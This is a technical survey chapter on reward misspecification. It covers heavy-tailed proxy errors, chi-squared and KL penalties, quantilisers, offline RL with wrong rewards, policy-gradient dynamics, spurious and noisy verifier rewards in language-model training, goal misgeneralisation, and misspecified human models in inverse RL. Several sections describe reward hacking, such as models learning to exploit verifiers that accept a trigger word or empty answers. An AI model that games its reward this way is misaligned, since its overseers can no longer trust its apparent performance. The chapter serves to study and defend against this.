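Normally distributed noise in the reward isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the intended reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that an answer scoring 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points better on the intended reward. Selecting harder still raises the intended reward, but by half as much as it raises the proxy. For the intended reward to fall, the error must either depend on the answer's quality or follow a different distribution.

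*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of optimisation depends crucially on the tail of the distribution of reward errors, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−λt) for every positive λ, and light-tailed otherwise.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the reference policy's average score is zero, and it gives an answer that scores at least t with probability q(t). Now change the policy so that it gives such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. The average score rises by at least about 1, because t × 1/t = 1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly

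(1/t) · log( (1/t) / q(t) ).

If q(t) = exp(−t), a light tail, the KL divergence needed for the extra point of reward stays at about 1 when t is large. If q(t) = 1/t³, a heavy tail, it is about (2/t) · log t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. The table gives exact values, along with the χ² divergence for the heavy tail.

| Score t | New probability of such answers | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | χ², heavy tail |
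|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average proxy reward without limit while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy near zero, by very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. If those scores are errors, people gain nothing from them. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy is heavy-tailed and the intended reward is light-tailed, some such policies do no better than the reference policy on the intended reward.

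The one-step formula for a KL penalty explains why the penalty limits the proxy reward when that reward is light-tailed. For a penalty of weight b, no policy's average reward can exceed b · KL + b · log Z, where R is the proxy reward and Z is the average of exp(R/b) under the reference policy. If R is light-tailed, Z is finite once b is large enough, so limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward. If R is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every b, and limiting the KL divergence does not limit the average reward.

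Light-tailed error doesn't ensure a good outcome by itself. Kwa and colleagues also assume that the error is independent of the intended reward, and that the reference policy already has some chance of producing arbitrarily good answers. Under these assumptions, weakening the penalty for departing from the reference policy raises the intended reward without limit. They think independence probably fails in practice. Their result for heavy tails also doesn't show that training will find the harmful policies, since these are only some of the policies with high scores.

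The paper tested two public reward models to see which case applies. It scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The paper also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03, whereas a heavy tail would allow enormous gains with little divergence. The result covers two small models from before mid-2024, and a light-tailed total score suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

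Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, since no answer can score above the cap. The agent may still prefer answers with moderate errors, as the three-routine agent did when the penalty was weak.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

The last column of the table suggests another remedy, a χ² penalty. For the same heavy tail, the χ² divergence grows with t as the KL divergence shrinks, so this penalty is large for rare, extreme behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues derive it from their definition of a reasonable proxy.

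By this definition, a proxy needs only a positive correlation r with the intended reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits, a much weaker requirement than unhackability. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less intended reward than the reference policy. A mediocre policy that still matches the reference policy doesn't count, and neither does optimising the negative of the intended reward, which nobody would choose as a proxy.

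The definition leads to a χ² penalty in a few steps. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the intended reward plus a remainder W, which is uncorrelated with the intended reward and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). Let L be the ratio of the new policy's occupancy measure to the reference policy's at each state and action. Moving to the new policy changes the average of any reward by the reference policy's average of (L − 1) times that reward, so

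gain in proxy = r · (gain in intended reward) + average of (L − 1) · W.

The χ² divergence is the average of (L − 1)², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the last term is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the lower bound, stated with the three-routine example, on the gain in intended reward. Designers can make that bound as high as possible by maximising the proxy minus a multiple of the square root of χ². The closer r is to 1, the smaller the multiple can be.

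The bound assumes little about the quality of the reference policy, but the new policy must visit only states and actions that the reference policy also visits, because otherwise χ² is infinite. Designers can check whether the bound guarantees any improvement by measuring every term in it except r, which they have to estimate.

χ² isn't easy to calculate for occupancy measures, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and estimated L from its output. They compared this method with a KL penalty on action probabilities in the same five settings in which unrestricted training led to reward hacking. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

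| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Grid world | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The χ² penalty did better in every column, though only slightly for the language model. A language model's whole answer counts as one action, so penalising occupancy there is the same as penalising action probabilities. In traffic and insulin dosing, the agent closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the intended reward, but in the pandemic it closed only 11%. One likely reason is that the best pandemic policy is very different from the reference policy, so an agent that has to stay close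 to the reference can't reach it. A KL penalty on how often the agent reached each state did slightly better in the pandemic, at −10.24.

These figures use the best penalty weight found for each method. Designers would have to choose the weight without seeing the intended reward, although the χ² method also worked over a wider range of weights.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

The derivation above assumes the worst about W but doesn't use everything the correlation implies. Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy whose intended reward is highest in the worst case. To find that worst case, write the intended reward as r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. If g is the policy's gain in proxy reward, then

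gain in intended reward ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The last term contains χ² − g² instead of χ² because part of the change in behaviour only raises the proxy, and the rest is uncorrelated with the proxy. This bound is never lower than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. It is also the best possible without further information, since some reward with the right correlation attains it.

Their algorithm repeatedly finds the worst reward for the current policy and then improves the policy under that reward. A second version assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This rules out some far-fetched rewards and lets designers see which weights would lower the policy's reward most. In five environments, both versions achieved higher worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

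The reference policy is still the main weakness. The worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low wherever that policy never goes, so the agent has to avoid those places. Designers also have to choose r, and if they set it too high, the intended reward may not be among those the agent has prepared for.

### Sampling from the best part of a trusted distribution

Another method needs no assumption about the proxy. Marklund and colleagues list it among proposals to limit optimisation power and credit it to Taylor in 2016. Her agent, called a quantiliser, starts with a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans people usually follow. It ranks them by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than looking for the plan with the highest proxy reward.

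Choosing from the top fraction multiplies the probability of each plan in it by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If each plan has some expected harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the trusted distribution.

If one trusted plan in 10,000 causes a disaster and q is 1%, the quantiliser causes one at most 1% of the time. It reaches that limit if the proxy ranks all the disastrous plans at the top. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. At n = 60,000, however, that guarantee is too loose to offer much protection.

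The bound applies to complete plans. An agent that instead picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely, because the tenfold increases at each step multiply.

A quantiliser has a χ² divergence of 1/q − 1, so the two correlation bounds also apply to it. The table assumes r = 0.9 and proxy scores that are normally distributed under the trusted policy. Gains are in standard deviations.

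| Fraction kept | Harm multiplied by at most | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

The guaranteed gain rises and then falls, like the intended reward in the warehouse, but the actual gain may not follow this pattern. If the error were independent and normally distributed, keeping only the top 1% would give a gain of 2.40, the highest in the table. But with a correlation of 0.9, it could also give a loss of 1.78, and designers who know only the correlation can't tell which they will get.

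The quantiliser's guarantee depends most on the trusted distribution. If people's usual plans already do harm, the quantiliser may do up to 1/q times as much. It also can't discover anything new. If only one trusted plan in a million is excellent, a quantiliser with q = 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing an excellent plan.

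## How the training method changes the effect of a wrong reward

The bounds for small errors describe the best policy for the proxy, which few training runs reach. The result of a run also depends on what the policy did before training, which behaviour it tries, and how the algorithm treats behaviour missing from its data. These factors can make a badly wrong reward harmless or a nearly right one useless. Robots have learned to do a task when trained on the negative of the intended reward, and language models have improved at mathematics when trained on random rewards.

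### Offline training and the survival instinct

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions itself. Each recorded step normally comes with a reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced these rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents with standard offline algorithms.

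In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards as fast as possible without falling. An attempt lasts at most 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for one algorithm, ATAC, on two sets of recordings.

| Recordings | Recorded attempts | Imitating them | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality | 457 | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
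| Random actions | 22 | 93 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 |

In these recordings, longer attempts tend to earn more true reward. The agents trained on wrong rewards generally hopped well, and in a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

An offline algorithm can't test what happens outside its recordings, so it is pessimistic and assigns low values to actions that lead there. Suppose hopping gives a reward of −1 per step under the negated reward. With γ = 0.99, hopping forever has a value of −100. An agent learning by trial and error would discover that falling ends the attempt and stops the negative rewards, so it would fall at once. But the recordings contain nothing after a fall. If the offline algorithm assigns a value of −200 to everything outside them, falling has a lower value than hopping, so the agent stays upright. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove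 that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it is given, however wrong, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions.

Staying within the recordings helps only if they are biased in the right direction. The theorem assumes that if a policy stays within them and does nearly as well as any such policy can under the wrong reward, it is also nearly optimal under the true reward. It also assumes that the recordings include everything the best policy does. Under these conditions, the regret shrinks towards zero as the amount of data and the degree of pessimism increase.

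Recordings of a perfect expert satisfy the requirement because an agent can stay within the recorded behavior only by copying the expert. Poor recordings can satisfy it too, because people often stop recording when something goes wrong. In a small grid world, the researchers cut short every attempt that touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent learned to reach the key with each of the three wrong rewards, but an agent that only imitated the recordings failed.

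The effect disappears when bad behaviour can also continue indefinitely. The simulated running robot halfcheetah can't end an attempt by falling, so all its recordings last 1,000 steps. Agents trained on this task with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. The reward also mattered more when the recordings came from a mixture of hopping or walking policies, because they showed several ways to survive. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On medium-quality recordings of a walking robot, an algorithm called CQL scored 81 with the true reward, 2 with zero rewards and 15 with negated rewards.

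Two details of the experiments make the robustness look somewhat greater than it is. The researchers tried up to four degrees of pessimism for each algorithm and kept the one that did best on the true reward. They also deleted the falls themselves from the hopping and walking data before training on wrong rewards. Deleting the falls from the random-action recordings and training on the true reward lengthened the average attempt from 79 steps to 567, so the deletion accounts for part of the difference in the table.

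Broad data coverage makes a bad reward easier to detect, but it also gives an offline agent more freedom to follow that reward. Narrow data can therefore serve as a safety measure. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets and found that ordinary offline training then roughly matched specialised safe algorithms, though in circling tasks the agents' safety violations were still two to six times the permitted level. Training on narrow data also preserves the data's faults. If the recordings contain only discriminatory decisions, relabelling them with a fair reward may not change what the agent learns.

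### Which outputs policy gradient reinforces

Developers usually train language models by policy gradient, which repeatedly adjusts the model in the direction that most increases its average reward. Suppose there is one prompt and the policy has an adjustable score θ(y) for each possible output y:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)), summed over all outputs z.

The average reward is V = Σ π(z) · r(z). Raising θ(y) slightly increases π(y) at the rate π(y) · (1 − π(y)) and reduces each other π(z) at the rate π(y) · π(z). The average reward therefore changes at the rate

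π(y) · r(y) − π(y) · Σ π(z) · r(z) = π(y) · (r(y) − V).

The difference r(y) − V is the output's advantage. Training raises an output's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the score of a good output rises very little if the model rarely produces it.

Shang and colleagues use this formula to classify reward errors by their effect on training. The table gives an example with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The altered reward wrongly lowers the mediocre output's reward from 0.8 to −1. "Pull" is an output's probability times its advantage at the start of training.

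| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Pull | Altered reward | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2% | 1 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.039 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.8 | 0.430 | −1 | −0.020 |
| Poor | 49% | −1 | −0.452 | −1 | −0.020 |

Under the true reward, training pushes toward the mediocre output twenty times as strongly as toward the best one. Training time here is the number of updates multiplied by their size. By time 8, the mediocre output has a probability of about 95% and the best output has a probability below 1%. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only about 0.3. Its probability falls to about 0.14% before it recovers, and it doesn't reach 90% until about time 4,100. Under the altered reward, it reaches 90% by time 23.

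Shang and colleagues call this error beneficial because it speeds up learning of the intended behaviour. They prove that the time saved can be as large as we like if the best output is rare enough to begin with. STARC and similar distances don't capture this benefit, since the true reward would score as perfect and the altered one as flawed. But the benefit depends on when training stops. At time 8, the average true reward is 0.72 for the run trained on the true reward and −0.06 for the run trained on the altered one.

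Other errors are benign. If a proxy gave the poor output −0.8 instead of −1 but left the other two at their true rewards, the poor output would still be below average and still lose probability. An error on a very unlikely output also has a negligible effect at first. A second theorem guarantees that the effect stays negligible if the output's starting probability is low enough, but this limit shrinks exponentially with the length of training. For a run that lasts until time 23, the starting probability must be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long runs, in which an agent may eventually find a rare exploit.

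Errors can do harm even when the proxy ranks the best output first. Suppose the proxy gives the poor output a reward of 0.9 and the other two outputs their true rewards. The optimal policy for this proxy always produces the best output, so a theorem about optimal policies predicts no loss. But training initially pushes the policy towards the poor output eight times as strongly as towards the best one, and the policy moves towards the poor output.

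All this assumes exact gradients, a single prompt, and a separate score for each output. In a neural network, reinforcing one output also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output delays training less if it resembles the best one, and may prevent the policy from reaching the best one if raising the score of one lowers the score of the other.

### Reward-model tests that allow for training

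Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair of answers equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the worse answer below the language model's current average, because training won't reinforce that answer. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the intended reward, and checked which measure best predicted the improvement.

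The harm-aware version of ranking accuracy usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to pairs of unlikely answers didn't consistently help, which suggests that errors on those answers aren't the main reason ranking accuracy predicts so poorly. Accuracy on a standard public benchmark was much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts. A developer choosing between reward models can't rely on either measure and still has to train with each model to see which works better.

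The formula for the pull is more directly useful for deciding whether to give partial credit. The same researchers trained a model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its reply with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the initial model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. In other cases, the model learned both with partial credit but not with the stricter reward. If the model almost never follows both instructions by chance, the stricter reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

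### Random and incorrect rewards for mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. They used GRPO, a common policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4% of the problems on the MATH-500 test.

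| An answer earned a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it contained a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of these rewards, though random rewards were less reliable. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or got worse unless the reward was informative. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all these models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

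Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason by writing Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the others. Every uninformative reward raised the share of answers with code to around 90% or more. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

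Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training. By that standard, most of the 21.4-point gain from random rewards does not count as an improvement, because prompting with the Python sentence alone gives 15 points. *Spurious Rewards* states in its revised abstract that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

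It is less clear why random rewards should reinforce a habit, because every answer has the same expected reward and so an expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a probability. If the limit is 20%, then once a word's probability has changed by more than that, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that bring it back. A word with a probability of 0.1 can pass the limit in either direction, so it is corrected both ways. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so it is corrected only when it falls too far, which pushes it upwards on average. Training on random rewards therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers turned clipping off, the reliable gains disappeared and the results varied widely from run to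 run.

Others think the model had memorised the test. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination, but takes its own training data for Qwen2.5-Math to be clean. According to the paper, clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

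Memorisation and clipping may both contribute, but neither fully explains the effect. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that the clipping effect is too weak to carry a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model received a mathematics instruction followed by random tokens instead of a question, and coin tosses decided its rewards. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model couldn't have memorised the training questions, because they were gibberish. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The paper reports the same pattern for a Qwen and a Llama model, so the effect seems to depend more on what a model can already do and what the prompt brings out than on the model's family.

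### How much error a verifier can have

The usual problem with a verifiable reward is a program that is mostly right. Let FP be the share of wrong answers it accepts and FN the share of correct answers it rejects. If these errors are random, a correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = 1 − FN − FP.

As long as J is positive, training still favours correct answers, but with a weaker signal. A verifier that reverses 40% of its verdicts has a J of 0.2. At 50%, J is zero and the reward carries no information about which answers are correct. Above 50%, J is negative and training favours wrong answers.

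Models can tolerate a high rate of reward errors. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the verdicts on 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with no errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that the way errors are spread also matters. Reversing all verdicts for up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3 to 4.7. In a third set of experiments, which combined a fixed amount of training with a KL penalty and no clipping, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Wrongly accepting answers also tends to do more damage than wrongly rejecting them, even at the same J.

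J is much less informative about systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic problems with deliberately faulty verifiers. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A fault that worked only half the time did not cause such losses, because the model gained too little reward from using it. The loss of accuracy tracked the trigger word's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage, much as the policy-gradient formula predicts.

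The outcome can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that used an AI judge and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

A systematic error that the model can't exploit acts more like random noise. In one experiment, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. Replacing 10% of an answer key with a model's own wrong answers lowered the score by 1.5 points, and replacing all of it lowered the score by 9.8. Shao and colleagues found a large gain with incorrect answers, which is compatible with these results because it was still 5 points smaller than the gain with correct ones.

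These figures come mostly from Qwen models, used in 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model. If Qwen has memorised the benchmarks, noisy verifiers may look less harmful than they are. Error rates measured before training also don't reliably predict error rates during training, because the model's answers change as it learns.

### When the reward is correct

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that earns full reward during training, then competently pursues that goal in situations where it differs from the intended one. In one example, an agent learned to follow an expert bot through coloured spheres instead of learning the correct order in which to visit them.

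The formula for the pull suggests that training favours whichever of two such solutions starts out more common. Suppose the agent initially follows the bot in 30% of attempts, works out the order for itself in 5%, and wanders in the rest. The first two earn a reward of 1 and wandering earns 0. The average reward is 0.35, so both successful strategies have an advantage of 0.65, but following has six times the pull because it is six times as common. By the time wandering has fallen to 1%, the agent follows the bot in about 97.6% of attempts and works out the order in only 1.4%. Training has made the intended strategy, working out the order, rarer even though it earns the maximum reward. A real network shares what it learns between strategies, so the figures are only illustrative, but the effect of random rewards depends on the same tendency to favour what is already common.

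An accurate reward therefore doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. The hopping robots show that agents can also learn the intended behaviour without an accurate reward, at least when the training data happen to favour it.

Making the reward function more accurate can't solve this problem, because the reward function contains no error. Designers instead have to include training situations in which the two goals earn different rewards, and a few may not be enough. If the bot is wrong in half the attempts, following it earns 0.5 on average and still starts with a pull of 0.09, against 0.04 for working out the order. If the bot is wrong in 80% of attempts, working out the order has the stronger pull, at about 0.04 against 0.03.

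## Learning the objective from people with a wrong model of people

Designers who can't write down what they want can use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain a record of somebody's behaviour. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Someone who eats biscuits every evening may love biscuits, or may want to lose weight and lack the willpower, and you can't tell which from the record alone. All the models in common use are much simpler than people, so the inferred reward will contain errors, some of which only change its scale while others reverse it.

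### Three models of choice

Most methods assume one of three models. Under optimal choice, the person takes only actions that are best for their reward. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q*(s, b)), summed over all actions b.

Here Q*(s, a) is the optimal action value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimal. Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximises total discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to α times the entropy of their choice at each step.

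The last two models agree on a single decision if β = 1/α, but they can differ over several steps. Suppose α = β = 1 and a person can turn left into a street with one café worth 1, or right into a street with ten cafés worth 0.5 each. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person turns right 38% of the time, because the best café is on the left. Someone who maximises causal entropy turns right 86% of the time, because they gain from having ten options.

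### Tea or coffee

Suppose a household robot watches what somebody drinks each morning, and let d be how much more they value tea than coffee. Under the Boltzmann model,

log( share of tea / share of coffee ) = β · d,

so the robot divides the log ratio it observes by the β it assumes. With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model that developers use to train reward models. The table shows what the robot infers from unlimited data when the person's real d and β are both 1. Except where the table says otherwise, the robot assumes β = 1.

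| What the robot's model gets wrong | Share of tea | Inferred d |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 1.0 |
| It assumes β = 2 | 73% | 0.5 |
| It assumes β = 0.1 | 73% | 10 |
| The person picks at random half the time | 62% | 0.47 |
| Coffee is easier to reach, which adds 0.8 to its pull | 55% | 0.2 |
| Coffee is much easier to reach, which adds 2 to its pull | 27% | −1.0 |
| The person is choosing for a guest with the opposite taste | 27% | −1.0 |

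With only two options, the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly as long as it puts the right drink first, so a wrong β or some random choices do no harm here. A wrong scale would still matter in training with a KL penalty. If the pull of convenience exceeds βd, the robot infers the opposite preference, and more data only makes it more confident in the wrong answer. A reward model trained on people's comparisons fails in the same way if the judges' liking for neat formatting outweighs the difference in quality between two answers.

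A third option makes random choices more harmful. Suppose water is worth 0 to the person, coffee 1.1 and tea 2. If the person picks at random half the time, the robot infers values of 0, 0.35 and 0.85. It still ranks tea first, but it prefers an even chance of tea or water to a guaranteed coffee, while the person prefers the coffee.

The robot can't discover such errors from the choices alone. Someone who prefers tea and has β = 1 behaves exactly like someone who prefers coffee by the same amount but has β = −1, and so tends to pick what they like less. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that degenerate solutions like this always exist when the reward and the behavioural model are learned together from one record, with a bias towards simple explanations.

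### Which errors the models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) define robustness generally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the behavioural model that the program assumes and g the real one. Each maps a reward function to a policy. Given unlimited data from a person with reward R, the program finds some reward R̂ with f(R̂) = g(R). The assumed model is robust to this misspecification if every such R̂ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that the program would succeed if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

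"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, or that they rank all policies in the same order. The table gives the results for both meanings.

| Assumed model | Inferred reward has the same best policies | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Generally not, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the only error is in β |
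| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If the only error is in α |

The optimal-choice model is fragile because the program treats every action it sees as one of the best. If the tea drinker has coffee 27% of the time, the program concludes that they like both equally. The Boltzmann model tolerates much more deviation, but its condition must hold in every state, and someone who always puts off a dull task until tomorrow violates that condition.

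*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, describes a person who looks at most four steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. The paper compared robots that were given the correct type of irrationality with robots that always assumed the Boltzmann model. In random environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward far more than the differences between types of irrationality did.

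### Small errors in the discount or the dynamics

The first definition treats two rewards as either equivalent or not, so it can't distinguish a slight error from a serious one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the error with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. Skalse and Abate prove that if the program assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between unrelated rewards. The result holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

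Suppose a person on the way home can stop at a shop, which brings a reward x at once and y at the next step, or go straight home for 0. Their discount factor is 0.90, so stopping is worth x + 0.90y. The true rewards are x = 1 and y = 0. A robot that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89 accepts any x and y for which x + 0.89y = 1. The true rewards satisfy this equation, but so do x = 179 and y = −200. If the robot adopts the second pair and later plans with the correct discount factor, stopping is worth 179 − 180 = −1, so it sends the person straight home.

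The ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour is harmful only because the robot assumed the wrong discount factor. If it had assumed 0.90 from the start, every reward that fitted the behaviour would have made stopping worth 1, and it wouldn't have mattered which one the robot chose.

The example needs two large rewards that almost cancel. With a discount error of 0.01, y must be below −100 to reverse the choice, and with an error of 0.001 it must be below −1,000. If the designers knew that no single reward exceeded 10 in size, the error of 0.01 could change the value of stopping by at most 0.1. The theorem places no such limit on rewards, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that it may fail for a restricted set of rewards. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

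A similar theorem covers errors in the transition probabilities. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person walks on a slippery grid. Trying to go right moves them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any leftward one. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, so the person behaves the same way under either. Without slipping, going right is better under the first reward function and going left is better under the second.

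This also explains the figure of 0.5. A robot that believes the grid isn't slippery sees the same behaviour in both cases, so it infers the same reward. On a grid without slipping, the two true rewards are 1 apart, so no inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both. If the error in the probabilities were very small, the rewards for individual outcomes would again have to be very large to produce this effect.

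Skalse and Abate also prove that even with a correct behavioural model, the inferred reward can be at distance 1 from the true reward if the transition probabilities or discount factor change between learning and use.

### A catastrophic example and a linear bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their program chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence from the person's real policy to the assumed one.

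When actions are continuous, a model of a person can be almost correct and still lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any assumed model and any recorded data, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model in every state, but whose real reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

Suppose a person's action is a number between 0 and 1, and the parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The robot has recorded one action near 1, so it infers that θ is near 1. But if people with θ near 0 are actually a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one, the recorded action is strong evidence that θ is near 0. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence between these people's actual behavior and the model's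 predictions is only about 0.01.

The construction works only if the quirk is at exactly the recorded action, and even a person with the quirk would choose a number in that interval less than once in a thousand times. Hong and colleagues therefore think the construction is unlikely to matter in practice.

The positive result assumes that the data determine a unique set of parameters and that the models are strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2D/c, where D is the KL divergence averaged over the states the person visits.

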